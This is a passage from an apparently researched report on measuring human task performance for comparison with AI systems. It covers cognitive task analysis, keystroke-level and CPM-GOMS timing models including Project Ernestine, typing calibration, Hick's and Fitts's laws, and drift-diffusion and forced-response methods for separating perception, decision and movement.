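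Because the checklists came from the same three surgeons, those figures compare what they said while teaching with what they could say under questioning. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used three additional surgeons to help create the list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway. On average, the three surgeons who taught it left out 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. There were only five decision steps, so each one was worth 20 percentage points of a surgeon's score. In later interviews, the surgeons described 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% with it, so they still missed about a third of the list under skilled questioning.

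In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The four who relied on memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so some of the difference may be due to the surgeon rather than the method.

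These were small studies by overlapping groups of researchers, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but in all three, unaided descriptions left out more than half of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to practice, which makes parts of a skill so automatic that experts are no longer conscious of them. The surgeons presumably still made the decisions they failed to mention. A test built only from what experts volunteer would therefore omit much of their judgment, and a machine could pass it while getting the omitted decisions wrong.

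### More experts, recordings and analysts

Interviewing several experts recovers some of the missing decisions. If each expert independently mentioned 35% of them, three experts would together mention about 73%, since 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73, and five would mention about 88%. The real gain is probably smaller, because experts in the same field are likely to have the same automatic habits. Advice on how many experts to interview varies. Sullivan and colleagues cite a recommendation of two to five. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes groups that typically have more than 15 experts, with interviews continuing until they yield little new information, and allows three to six months for the work.

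Recordings show actions that nobody mentioned. The analyst can check a video or game replay for actions that don't match a row in the table, then ask the expert what prompted them. Recordings of several experts doing the same task also show which actions vary between them, and so where there may be a real choice. But a recording can't show a decision to do nothing. A surgeon who considers taking a tissue sample and decides against it may leave no visible trace, so the analyst still has to ask.

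The analysts are another source of error. Sullivan and colleagues used only one analyst, so they couldn't check whether someone else would have drawn up the same list. Militello and Hutton noted that their method lacked established measures of reliability and validity. An evaluator can partly address this by having two analysts classify the same material separately before they discuss it.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance:

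kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two analysts each label 50% of failures as choosing, 30% as seeing and 20% as doing. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68. The evaluator should also check which labels they disagree on, because confusing seeing with choosing matters more for a claim about judgment than disagreeing about the name of a step. Even when agreement is high, both analysts may be making the same mistake.

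### Language models as raters

Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that cognitive task analysis takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of focused expertise, and some researchers have begun giving parts of the job to language models. *KRAIL* (2024) uses four AI agents to extract tasks, circumstances, mental activities and time limits from material about human errors. *Human Tool* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to break a goal into subtasks and mark the ones that need human participation. Such systems can draft a task hierarchy quickly, but models learn largely from what people have written, so their drafts may omit the same automatic decisions that experts leave out.

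Other researchers have models rate how much a task demands of particular mental abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a set of 16,108 test questions that GPT-4o rated from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and attention. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 cases, with three people on each, and then discussed their differences to agree on final ratings. Their agreement with one another before discussion was 0.83, on an index where 1 is perfect and above 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings was 0.86.

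These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the index compares the spread of the ratings with what random ratings would produce. By its usual formula, two raters who always disagreed by exactly one level on this six-level scale would also score 0.83. The ratings' success in predicting which questions AI models would answer correctly is better evidence that they capture something real. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor using the ratings picked the one the model got right about 84% of the time. On whole benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen, the figure was 75%. This supports using the ratings to predict AI performance, but it doesn't show that they describe what the questions demand of people.

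Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted the approach to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They started with 18 capabilities drawn from psychology, had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rate more than 19,500 test items on each, and compared the two models' rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was highest for reasoning about other people's beliefs and desires (0.81). It was lower for planning (0.53) and, among the capabilities the researchers kept, lowest for imagining the results of possible actions (0.38). These last two capabilities are central to many decisions.

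The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the models showed almost no agreement: controlling one's attention and impulses (0.09) and remembering to carry out a plan (−0.03). On the second, the two models' ratings were still within one level of each other for 82% of items. Raters can give similar numbers when most items fall within a narrow range, even if they don't agree on which items are harder.

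Prunty and colleagues then merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight, because hard items tended to require several at once and the ratings rose and fell together. One merged group combines planning with remembering how to perform learned skills. Another combines recognizing patterns with holding information in mind and switching between tasks. This makes sense for estimating a model's overall strengths, but it makes seeing, choosing and doing harder to separate. The items were also mostly text, and the researchers left out physical coordination because they were profiling AI systems, so the scores can't show how much of a person's result comes from manual skill.

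To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues also surveyed 410 workers, who chose the five most important capabilities for each of their main activities. The workers rarely chose spatial reasoning or thinking about their own thinking. The researchers suggest that people may overlook these abilities because they use them without noticing, and propose rating the work itself with detailed scales instead of relying on workers' accounts.

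## Estimating the time spent on keys and pointing

A list of decisions shows where people choose during a task, but not how much of their time goes into typing and pointing. For routine computer work, the keystroke-level model can estimate this from standard times. Card, Moran and Newell (1980) introduced the model in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, mainly for designers of computer systems. Their standard times appear in *The Keystroke-Level Model*, a chapter of the book they published in 1983:

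| Operator | Action | Standard time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key or button | 0.2 s for an average skilled typist |
| P | Point at something on the screen with a mouse | 1.1 s |
| H | Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| D | Draw straight lines with a mouse | 0.9 s per line plus 0.16 s per centimetre |
| M | Prepare mentally for the next actions | 1.35 s |
| R | Wait for the computer | Measured for each system |

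The pointing time is an average, because people take longer to reach small or distant targets (Fitts's law). D applies to only one kind of drawing program, so most analyses don't need it. R includes only the time when the user has nothing else to do. If the computer takes 2 seconds to respond and the user spends 1.35 of them preparing the next step, the analyst adds 0.65 seconds.

Suppose someone wants to replace one five-letter word with another in BRAVO, an early text editor with a mouse. They move a hand to the mouse, point to the word, click, return to the keyboard, press R for "replace", type the new word and press Escape. These eight keystrokes or clicks, one pointing movement and two hand movements take 3.5 seconds, and two mental preparations bring the total to 6.2 seconds. In POET, an editor that uses typed commands, the same change takes 15 keystrokes. The physical action takes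 less time, 3 seconds, but four mental preparations bring the total to 8.4 seconds.

### Where people stop to prepare

An analyst can observe keystrokes but has to infer where a person prepares for the next ones. Card and colleagues wrote rules to make these guesses consistent. The analyst first puts an M before every keystroke that isn't part of ordinary text or numbers, and before every pointing movement that selects a command. They then delete the M in four situations:

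- *The person already expects the action.* People click as soon as they reach a target, so the click needs no preparation of its own.
- *Several keystrokes form a unit.* Someone typing the command "print" prepares once for the whole word.
- *One closing key follows another.* Users who have to press Return twice soon learn to do it in one go.
- *The key closes something that never changes*, such as a command name. If the text before it varies, the M stays.

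In the BRAVO example, these rules leave one M before the R and one before Escape, which ends a word that is different each time.

The rules all reflect the idea that people prepare for a familiar group of actions at once, and that experts have larger groups. In *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, a guide for designers, Kieras (1993) shows how much this matters with the example of deleting a file by dragging its icon to a trash can. The hand movements take 3.5 seconds for anyone. A newcomer who looks for each item and checks each step needs seven preparations, while an experienced user needs two. Kieras recommends 1.2 seconds for each M, so the newcomer takes about 12 seconds and the experienced user about 6.

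### What the model leaves out

Kieras uses M for routine acts, such as remembering a filename or finding something on the screen, and explicitly excludes problem-solving, so M does not measure judgment. A single standard time works because pauses of this kind are fairly uniform. If an accountant takes 1.35 seconds to recall how to insert a row in a spreadsheet and ten minutes to decide whether the sales forecast in it is believable, the model covers only the recall.

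Card and colleagues divided the time for each small piece of work into acquisition, when a person understands what to do and chooses a method, and execution. They counted mental preparation (M) as part of execution, so the term covers more than physical actions. Acquiring an edit took people 2 to 3 seconds when they read it from a marked-up page. Acquisition took 5 to 30 seconds in routine design work, where people had to think of the next step themselves, and could take longer in creative writing. Most of the judgment happens during acquisition, and the model doesn't predict that time.

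The model also applies only to an expert who uses a known method and makes no errors. Each condition can fail in a human baseline. Even among experts, times for text-editing tasks can differ by a factor of three. The analyst has to supply the method, so if one participant writes a formula and another types 200 totals by hand, each needs a separate estimate. The choice between the methods may itself be a matter of judgment. One user in a study by Card and colleagues spent 25% of her time dealing with errors.

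The researchers tested the model by comparing its predictions with measured times for 1,280 combinations of user, system and task, drawn from 28 users, 10 computer systems and 14 tasks. The root-mean-square error was about 21% of the predicted time. They had estimated the length of M from the same experiment, so predictions for new tasks may be somewhat less accurate. Random errors partly cancel out over a long session, but if the standard typing time is wrong for a particular person, the error grows with every keystroke.

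### The most that faster hands could save

Even a rough estimate can show how much of a machine's advantage in speed could come from execution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person takes 600 seconds to finish a task on a computer, and a log shows what their hands did:

| Action | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 1,200 × 0.2 s | 240 s |
| Pointing movements | 30 × 1.1 s | 33 s |
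| Clicks | 30 × 0.2 s | 6 s |
| Hand movements | 20 × 0.4 s | 8 s |
| Total | | 287 s |

If the person could carry out every action instantly, the task would still take 313 seconds. The greatest possible speed-up from better execution is therefore

total time / (total time − execution time) = 600 / 313 ≈ 1.92.

Realistic improvements save much less. Someone who typed twice as fast would save 120 seconds and finish 1.25 times as quickly.

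Suppose a machine does the same task equally well in 100 seconds, which makes it six times as fast. Execution can account for a factor of at most 1.92. The remaining factor of about 3.1 has to come from reading, preparing, deciding and waiting. The same calculation can help with the human task times that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to rate how hard tasks are for machines. But removing the typing time doesn't correct for any errors that a person's slips of the hand left in the finished work.

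The 313 seconds aren't all judgment either. If the task included 60 routine preparations, they would take 81 seconds and leave 232 for everything else. A program that issues commands directly has no menus to search, so an evaluator might reasonably remove these preparations as well, which would raise the limit to about 2.6. This figure is best reported separately because M is the least certain part of the estimate.

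### Typing and thinking at the same time

The limit of 1.92 assumes that people stop thinking while they type, which is often false. Suppose that for 120 of the 240 seconds of typing, the person was also working out what to write next. They would still need those 120 seconds without the typing, so removing execution saves only 167 seconds. The task then takes 433 seconds, and the greatest possible speed-up falls to about 1.39.

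Skilled typing relies on this kind of overlap. John (1993) modeled it in *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing*. In the model, perceiving a word takes 340 milliseconds, recalling its spelling takes 50 milliseconds, and starting each keystroke takes 50 milliseconds. The typist normally reads up to three words ahead while still typing earlier ones.

To deal with overlap, John and other researchers extended GOMS, an older way of describing computer tasks by their goals, operators, methods and selection rules. In the extended version, CPM-GOMS, "CPM" stands for both "cognitive, perceptual, motor" and "critical path method", a scheduling tool used by project managers. The analyst draws a box for each small act of seeing, thinking or moving, labels it with its duration, and connects it to any box that has to wait for it. Acts of different kinds can take place at the same time, but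 each hand, for example, can do only one thing at once. The critical path is the chain of boxes that determines the total time. Acts outside it have slack, so they could take a little longer without delaying the end.

A telephone operator reading a code on a screen needs 50 milliseconds to decide to look, 50 to start the eye movement and 180 to make it, so their eyes are in place after 280. If the computer starts fetching the code at the same moment and needs 430 milliseconds to display it, the operator has to wait. Reading the code takes another 290 milliseconds and checking it takes 50, so the total is 770. The operator's eyes are in place 150 milliseconds before the code appears, so moving them faster would save nothing. Displaying the code 100 milliseconds sooner would save 100, but displaying it 200 milliseconds sooner would save only 150, because the code would then appear before the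 operator's eyes were in place.

### Project Ernestine

These durations come from *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993), which describes the best-known test of the method. New England Telephone was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators. These operators answered when a customer dialled 0, connected calls such as collect and calling-card calls, and recorded who should pay. Each second saved on an average call was worth about $3 million a year to NYNEX, the parent company.

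The proposed workstation looked like an obvious improvement because its screen had icons and windows, its most common keys were closer together, and most types of call needed fewer keystrokes. A simple forecast deducted 0.28 seconds for every keystroke saved and 0.88 seconds because the new machine could fill a screen sooner. Gray and colleagues report that the forecast saving, weighted by how common each type of call was, came to 18.6%, or 4.1 seconds per call. The 4.1 seconds are hard to reconcile with those deductions, since the new machine saved at most four keystrokes on any type of call. Without the weighting, the forecast saving was still 5.2%.

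Gray and colleagues then made their own prediction using CPM-GOMS. They filmed experienced operators handling scripted calls on the old workstation and charted one call of each of 15 types. They redrew the charts for the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. After weighting the call types by how common they were, they predicted that the average call would take 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation.

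Meanwhile, the company ran a field trial with real customers. For four months, 24 operators used the new workstation and 24 used the old one, with the two groups matched for earlier speed and shifts. The trial sampled 78,240 calls. Operators on the new workstation improved during the first month and then levelled off. Over the remaining three months, they took 0.65 seconds (3.4%) longer per call than the other group, which would have cost nearly $2 million a year. According to a short earlier account, *The Precis of Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1992), people at first assumed something was wrong with the trial. The charts helped persuade them that the workstation was at fault.

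Most of the delay came from the new workstation's screen display. It was quicker to fill a whole screen but 0.57 seconds slower to show the first line. Operators needed that line to choose a greeting, but they didn't need the rest of the screen yet, so displaying it sooner usually didn't help.

Removing keystrokes didn't help much either. In one calling-card call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning and added one at the end. Operators had pressed the first two keys while they greeted the customer and listened, so dropping them saved no time. The call couldn't end until they pressed the added key, so that keystroke lengthened the call by its full duration. The call therefore took longer, even though it had one fewer keystroke. Moving the keys closer together also had a drawback. On the old keyboard, the key that released a finished call was on the far left, and the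 left hand could move there while the right hand was still busy. On the new keyboard, it was on the right, and Gray and colleagues expected operators to press it with the right hand, which first had to finish its other work.

The near-perfect match between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds makes the method look more accurate than it was. For individual types of call, the predicted times ranged from far too short to far too long, and eight of the 15 were more than 20% off. Many of these errors cancelled out in the average. They also had less effect on the difference between the two workstations, because they affected both in much the same way. The charts correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 types and showed why, which is stronger evidence for the method than the agreement to within 0.02 seconds.

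In this task, 64% of the time went on conversation, 16% on waiting for the system and 11% on keying and reading, according to *CSC 428F/2514F Notes 22* (1997), a set of university lecture notes. Instant keying and reading would have made calls at most 1.12 times as fast, and calculating that limit would have been a useful warning here too. The notes suggest that recorded greetings would have saved more time. An earlier paper, *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* (Gray, John and colleagues), concludes that the company should have redesigned the task instead of the workstation.

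Drawing such charts takes a lot of work, so the method suits a small number of representative tasks. In *Predictive Engineering Models Based on the EPIC Architecture*, Kieras, Wood and Meyer tried to reduce this work by writing general rules for how an operator handles calls and having a computer simulation work out the timing of each call. The simulation predicted total call times with useful accuracy. For a human baseline, an evaluator could chart a few typical stretches of work and use the charts to estimate how much of the typing overlaps with thinking.

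### Measuring each person's own speed

The standard estimate of 0.2 seconds per keystroke is for someone who types 55 words a minute. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) measured how much typists vary by having 168,960 volunteers each copy 15 sentences. Their average speed was 52 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 20. The time between keystrokes averaged 0.24 seconds overall, 0.12 for the fastest tenth of typists and 0.48 for the slowest tenth. Most of the volunteers were young and came from a website that offers typing tests and courses, so the figures may well be different for office workers.

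In the 600-second example, the same actions take about 193 seconds at the pace of the fastest tenth, so better execution could speed up the task by a factor of at most 1.47. At the average pace, they take about 333 seconds, and the limit rises to 2.25. At the pace of the slowest tenth, they take 624 seconds, which is longer than the whole task. An evaluator who used a standard time could therefore attribute far too much or too little of a person's time to typing.

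Levine and Koester (1994) found a similar problem in *Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system* when they predicted how much faster people would write with software that suggests words. With model times that weren't based on the participants' own performance, the predicted improvement was off by 11 percentage points for able-bodied users and 53 points for users with spinal cord injuries.

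An evaluator can avoid much of this error by timing each participant before the main task:

1. *Have them copy text on the keyboard they will use.* They should read it first, so that the test measures typing and not comprehension. The text should resemble what they will type in the task, since Card and colleagues list 0.5 seconds per key for random letters and 0.75 for complex codes.
2. *Calculate the time per keystroke.* Card and colleagues divide the total time by the number of correct keystrokes, which spreads the cost of corrections over the rest. If someone presses 300 keys in a minute and 30 of them are mistakes or deletions, the result is 60 / 270, or about 0.22 seconds.
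3. *Time their pointing.* The participant clicks on targets with about the same sizes and distances as those in the task. The evaluator subtracts the time for the click to get P.
4. *Recalculate the limit with these times.* Reporting the result with standard times as well shows how much the calibration changed it.

The time per keystroke has to match the way the evaluator counts keystrokes. The 0.22 seconds already include corrections, so the evaluator should multiply them only by correct keystrokes. If a log counts every key, including deletions, the evaluator should use the plain average, 60 / 300 or 0.2 seconds, to avoid counting corrections twice. Dhakal and colleagues found that about 6% of key presses were deletions, so the difference isn't trivial.

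### Interpreting pauses in a log

The evaluator also needs to know how many keys people pressed, which is hard to estimate from the finished document. In 1982, Whiteside, Archer and colleagues logged keystrokes while people used text editors in their normal work. Only about half of the keystrokes entered text. About a quarter moved the cursor and an eighth deleted something. People now do much of this with a mouse or touchpad, so a log should record the time of each key press, pointer movement and click.

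The evaluator can then use the log to divide each gap between keystrokes into typing time and a pause. If a participant needs 0.2 seconds per key when copying text and a gap in the task lasts 4 seconds, the evaluator can assign 0.2 seconds to typing and 3.8 to a pause. The evaluator can't tell from the log alone whether the person spent that pause reading, thinking, waiting for the computer or looking out of the window.

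Researchers who study typing often discard long gaps between keystrokes. Dhakal and colleagues left gaps of more than 5 seconds out of their timing calculations, and excluded people with gaps of more than 50 seconds as obviously distracted. That makes sense when people are copying sentences. In a study of judgment, the same rule could remove the pauses that matter most, since people doing routine design work took 5 to 30 seconds to decide on the next step.

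Other records can explain some of the pauses. A screen recording shows when a page was loading or when the participant had opened their email, and an eye tracker shows whether they were looking at the text. The evaluator can also replay the session for the participant soon afterwards and ask what they were attending to during each long pause. None of these methods is conclusive, because someone can look at a paragraph while thinking about something else. People can also plan their next sentence while typing, so steady typing doesn't show that they weren't thinking.

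Calculating the limit under different assumptions is therefore safer than forcing every pause into a category. Suppose 50 of the 600 seconds in the earlier example remain unexplained. If the person was working during them, the greatest speed-up from better execution is still 1.92. If the person was distracted, the task took 550 seconds, of which 263 weren't execution, and the limit is 2.09. If the person was working throughout and also thinking during 120 seconds of typing, the limit is 1.39. The evaluator could report that faster execution would make this person at most 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast, depending on what happened during the pauses and the typing.

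## Separating perception, decision and movement in measured responses

A keystroke log can time a pause of several seconds, but it can't show what a player did in the 400 milliseconds between an opponent's attack and the player's block. Psychologists have studied responses this short since the 1860s. They usually ask people to repeat a simple response many times, and they change one feature of the task to see how the response times and errors change.

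### Subtraction and additive factors

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed comparing two tasks that seem to differ by a single mental step. Suppose someone takes 300 milliseconds to press a key whenever a light comes on, but 450 milliseconds when they must press the left key for a green light and the right key for a red one. By Donders's reasoning, the extra 150 milliseconds is the time they need to tell the colours apart and choose a key.

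The subtraction is valid only if the added step leaves the other steps unchanged, which may not be the case. Someone with one key can hold a finger ready and press as soon as they see anything, while someone with two keys can't fully prepare either movement. Part of the 150 milliseconds may therefore come from a slower press.

Haith and Bestmann (2018), in *Preparation of Movement*, describe a similar problem with experiments that give people hints about a coming movement. The hints shorten reaction times, but the reduction is probably a poor measure of the time spent preparing the movement. In some of these experiments, people had to work out the movement from letters, and their reaction times were 500 to 700 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 milliseconds when reaching for a target they can see. Deciphering the letters could account for much of the difference.

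In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg suggested keeping the stages of a task the same and making the task harder in two ways. Suppose that dimming the light adds 40 milliseconds to the response time and an awkward arrangement of keys adds 100. If the two changes affect separate stages, making both should add 140. If the combined effect is larger or smaller, they probably affect a stage in common.

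*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) contains an interaction of this kind. Twenty students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. When told to be quick, they averaged 0.49 seconds on easy clouds and 0.52 on hard ones. When told to be accurate, they averaged 0.63 and 0.75. Difficulty added 30 milliseconds under the instruction to be quick and 120 under the instruction to be accurate, so by Sternberg's reasoning difficulty and caution affect the same stage. This makes sense, because a careful person watches a confusing cloud for longer before answering.

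Sternberg's method doesn't measure how long any stage lasts. It also assumes that each stage finishes before the next begins, but stages can overlap, as they do in skilled typing.

### How choices and distances add time

People respond more slowly when they have more options, but each extra option adds less time than the one before. Hick's law, named after the psychologist William Hick, describes the pattern:

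response time = b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, and b depends on the person and the task. If b is 150 milliseconds, choosing among seven options takes 150 × log₂ 8 = 450 milliseconds, and choosing among fifteen takes 600. The law predicts how long people take to pick the answer when each signal has one known answer. Picking a known answer is a small part of judgment in a game or an office.

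Movement times follow a similar curve. Fitts's law, which Paul Fitts published in 1954, gives the time to reach a target of width W at distance D:

movement time = k₁ + k₂ × log₂(2D / W)

The logarithm is called the index of difficulty. A button 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has an index of log₂ 16 = 4. The constants k₁ and k₂ have to be measured for particular people using a particular device.

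Jiang, Kundu and Claypool (2020), in *Game Player Response Times versus Task Dexterity and Decision Complexity*, studied choices and movements in two online experiments with a total of 154 people. In the first, 66 people watched a white box and pressed a key when it changed colour. With one choice, the box always turned green and they pressed Z. The two-choice version added yellow, for which they pressed X, and the three-choice version added blue, for which they pressed C. In the second experiment, 88 people clicked on circles of two sizes that appeared at random distances from the centre of the screen.

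Compared with a single choice, response times were about 50% longer with two choices and roughly twice as long with three. Hick's formula predicts increases of 58% and 100%. For the circles, Jiang and colleagues fitted a line of 0.49 + 0.08 × index of difficulty, in seconds. The line predicts that people would need 0.49 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.81 seconds to notice and click the button 400 pixels away. The index explained only about 12% of the variation in their times, so the line predicts individual clicks poorly.

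The researchers reported the size of each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.8 is already large. The gap between one and two choices was 2.0, between two and three it was 1.0, and between one and three it was 2.8. (The paper prints the last two figures the other way round, which contradicts its own test statistics.)

Self-rated gaming skill had a smaller effect. People with high and low ratings differed by 0.64 on the choice tasks and 0.51 on a plain reaction test, and neither difference was statistically significant. On the circles, high-rated players were faster than medium-rated ones by 0.58, but not clearly faster than low-rated ones. Adding one option to a test could therefore change a human baseline more than recruiting keen gamers would, though professionals might differ more from the average. Different people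 took part in the two experiments, so the results can't show whether those who choose quickly also move quickly.

The way a game displays information can also change response times when the decision stays the same. Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather (2025), in *Designing for Response Tasks*, had 25 people press a button when a moving marker entered a target zone, as in many fishing and cooking games. People responded faster when the marker moved along a straight bar than when it circled a dial or was a shrinking ring. The rule for pressing and the time the marker spent in the zone were the same on every display.

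### The drift-diffusion model

Slow hands and caution both lengthen the average response, but the drift-diffusion model can separate them by also using people's errors and the spread of their times. It assumes that someone choosing between two responses collects noisy evidence until they have enough for one of them. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) gives the usual equation:

dX = v dt + σ dW

X is the evidence so far, dt is a very short time step, and dW is random noise. The person chooses one response when X rises to an upper boundary, a, and the other when it falls to 0. Researchers fix the size of the noise, σ, to set the scale. Some use 1 and others 0.1, so estimates from different papers aren't always directly comparable.

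Four quantities describe how someone responds:

- *Drift rate* (v) is how quickly evidence builds up on average. A higher rate makes responses both faster and more accurate, and can mean that the person is better at the task or that the task is easier.
- *Boundary separation* (a) is how much evidence the person requires. A wide separation means caution, with slower responses and fewer errors.
- *Starting point* is where the evidence begins. If it is closer to one boundary, the person is biased towards that response.
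- *Non-decision time* covers perception and movement. The model adds it to the decision time.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each judge hundreds of dot clouds and take 600 milliseconds per cloud on average. The figures are invented, but they follow from the model with σ = 1, no bias and a drift rate of 2 for both people.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correct responses | 88% | 95% |
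| Standard deviation of response times | 146 ms | 244 ms |
| Boundary separation | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean decision time | 190 ms | 340 ms |
| Non-decision time | 410 ms | 260 ms |

An evaluator can observe the first three rows and use them to calculate the others. A shortcut called the EZ method does this with three formulas. If P is the proportion of correct responses, V is the variance of the response times in seconds squared, and L = ln(P / (1 − P)), then

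v⁴ = L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / V

a = L / v

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

For Ben, P is about 0.953, so L is about 3. His response-time variance is 0.244², or about 0.06. Together, these values give a drift rate of 2 and a boundary separation of 1.5. His mean decision time is (1.5 / 4) × 0.905, or about 0.34 seconds, which leaves 0.26 seconds of non-decision time.

Ana and Ben are equally good at judging which way the dots move. Ben makes fewer mistakes because he waits for more evidence, and Ana is no faster overall because she loses 150 milliseconds on steps other than gathering evidence. If she became as cautious as Ben, she would also be right 95% of the time, but would take 750 milliseconds. A machine that scored 95% would be more accurate than Ana is now, but not necessarily better at judging the dots' direction.

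The evaluator can't tell from the model whether Ana has slow hands or slow eyes, because non-decision time includes both. The evaluator could have her repeat the task with a lighter button. If her non-decision time dropped, her hands would be at least partly responsible.

### How well non-decision time can be recovered

More elaborate methods than EZ search for the values that best reproduce the whole distribution of correct and incorrect response times. They need many responses. According to *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research*, about 100 trials give fairly reliable drift rates in the basic model, and more than 500 bring no further gain.

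*Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model* reports that, on simulated data, almost all correlations between true and estimated non-decision times were above 0.99, the best result for any of the parameters. Unlike the simulated responses, people's responses may not follow the model exactly.

Dutilh and colleagues provided a harder test by giving 17 teams of experts real data from the dot task. The teams compared 14 pairs of conditions without knowing how the conditions differed, and had to infer whether difficulty, caution, bias or non-decision time had changed. On average, 71% of their answers matched what the experimenters had intended. The experimenters had not intended to change non-decision time in any pair, but when students had been more cautious in one condition, the diffusion analyses tended to find a longer non-decision time there. When Dutilh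 and colleagues ignored the answers about non-decision time, one team's score rose from 75% to 93%.

The teams may have been right, since people who are told to be accurate might also check which button they are about to press, which would lengthen the movement stage. But if the model wrongly attributed caution to non-decision time, an evaluator could conclude that a careful player was slow to move. The opposite error is also possible. *A spurious correlation between difference scores in evidence-accumulation model parameters* describes data sets in which people whose estimated caution rose more from an easy to a hard condition tended to show a smaller rise, or a fall, in non-decision time, with a correlation of around −0.70.

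Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024), in *Non-Decision Time*, measured the delay without fitting a model. They flashed a distractor shortly after the target and looked for the earliest moment when it made responses less frequent. Before that moment, either the distractor hadn't yet reached the parts of the brain making the decision or the response could no longer be stopped. The time from the flash to its first effect is therefore the minimum time for seeing and moving combined.

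In a shape-judging task, this delay averaged 268 milliseconds for bright shapes and 290 for dim ones. A standard diffusion fit gave close averages, 276 and 291, but the fitted values accounted for at most 12% of the differences between individuals in the measured delay. The EZ method did little better on this task, although it accounted for at least 74% on a letter task with 14 people. The linear ballistic accumulator model gave only 88 and 119 milliseconds for the shapes, far less than the measured minimum.

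Fitted non-decision times seem to capture something stable about a person. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* found correlations of 0.33 to 0.43 between people's values on different tasks. But Bompas and colleagues point out that published estimates range from zero, which is biologically impossible, to more than a second. An evaluator can use the model to estimate a group's typical delay, but shouldn't subtract each person's fitted value from their response times without another measurement to support it.

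### Quick choices and long deliberation

*Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists four assumptions behind the model: evidence builds up continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and people respond quickly. These are reasonable when someone is deciding whether a string of letters is a word, but not when a chess player spends three minutes on a move. The player thinks of several candidate moves, examines one, finds a problem and goes back to another, so the decision has many stages and the relevant evidence keeps changing. Fitting the model would also require hundreds of similar positions, which the player won't meet in one game.

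*Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* similarly concludes that the exact length of longer decisions is hard to interpret and that researchers need better models of deliberation. This is less of a problem for a human baseline, because seeing and moving take up a negligible share of a three-minute decision, just as typing did for the forecasters.

Fast games fall between these cases. A Melee match has too many options and too few repeated situations for the diffusion model, but an evaluator could show players hundreds of short clips and ask them to choose between attacking and blocking. The tutorial *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses* recommends checking that a new task like this meets the model's assumptions before relying on the results. Even if the model fit well, it would describe only the choice in the clips, not the player's overall tactics.

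### Fixing the moment of response

Another method controls when people respond instead of modelling how they decide. In a forced-response experiment, the participant hears four evenly spaced tones and has to start moving on the last one. The target appears at an unpredictable moment shortly before that tone, so the participant sometimes has 250 milliseconds to prepare and sometimes almost none. People can only guess when they have too little time, so plotting accuracy against preparation time shows how much time they need to respond correctly.

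Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer used the method in 2016 with ten people reaching for one of eight targets. When participants could start as soon as they were ready, they began moving an average of 212 milliseconds after the target appeared. When the tones forced them to move earlier, they needed only about 130 milliseconds to prepare an accurate movement. On average, they had been waiting 78 milliseconds longer than necessary. The researchers later answered a critic in *Response to Weinberg Journal Club*.

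People seem to wait because they can't time the start of a movement exactly. In a second experiment, Haith and colleagues gradually shortened a deadline from 900 to 186 milliseconds. Participants' average starting time fell to 146 milliseconds, but their error rate rose from 3% to 24%. The researchers closely predicted these errors by assuming that the brain sets the start time of a movement independently of whether preparation has finished. If so, people who wait a little longer are less likely to start moving before they know where to go.

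Weinberg objected that people take longer over harder tasks, so preparation must partly determine when a movement starts. Haith and colleagues replied that people would rarely move too early if they moved only once preparation had finished. They suggested that the motor system keeps an up-to-date response ready, and that the movement starts when the person commits to a decision.

They also suggested that the 78-millisecond wait may form part of the non-decision time in models like drift-diffusion. In a study they cite by Resulaj and colleagues, non-decision time was 82 milliseconds longer when people chose when to respond than when the experimenters chose. People can give up the wait, so it isn't a physical limit, but they become less accurate when they do. If an evaluator comparing people with a machine removed the wait as if it were slow movement, they would credit people with a combination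 of speed and accuracy that people can't achieve.

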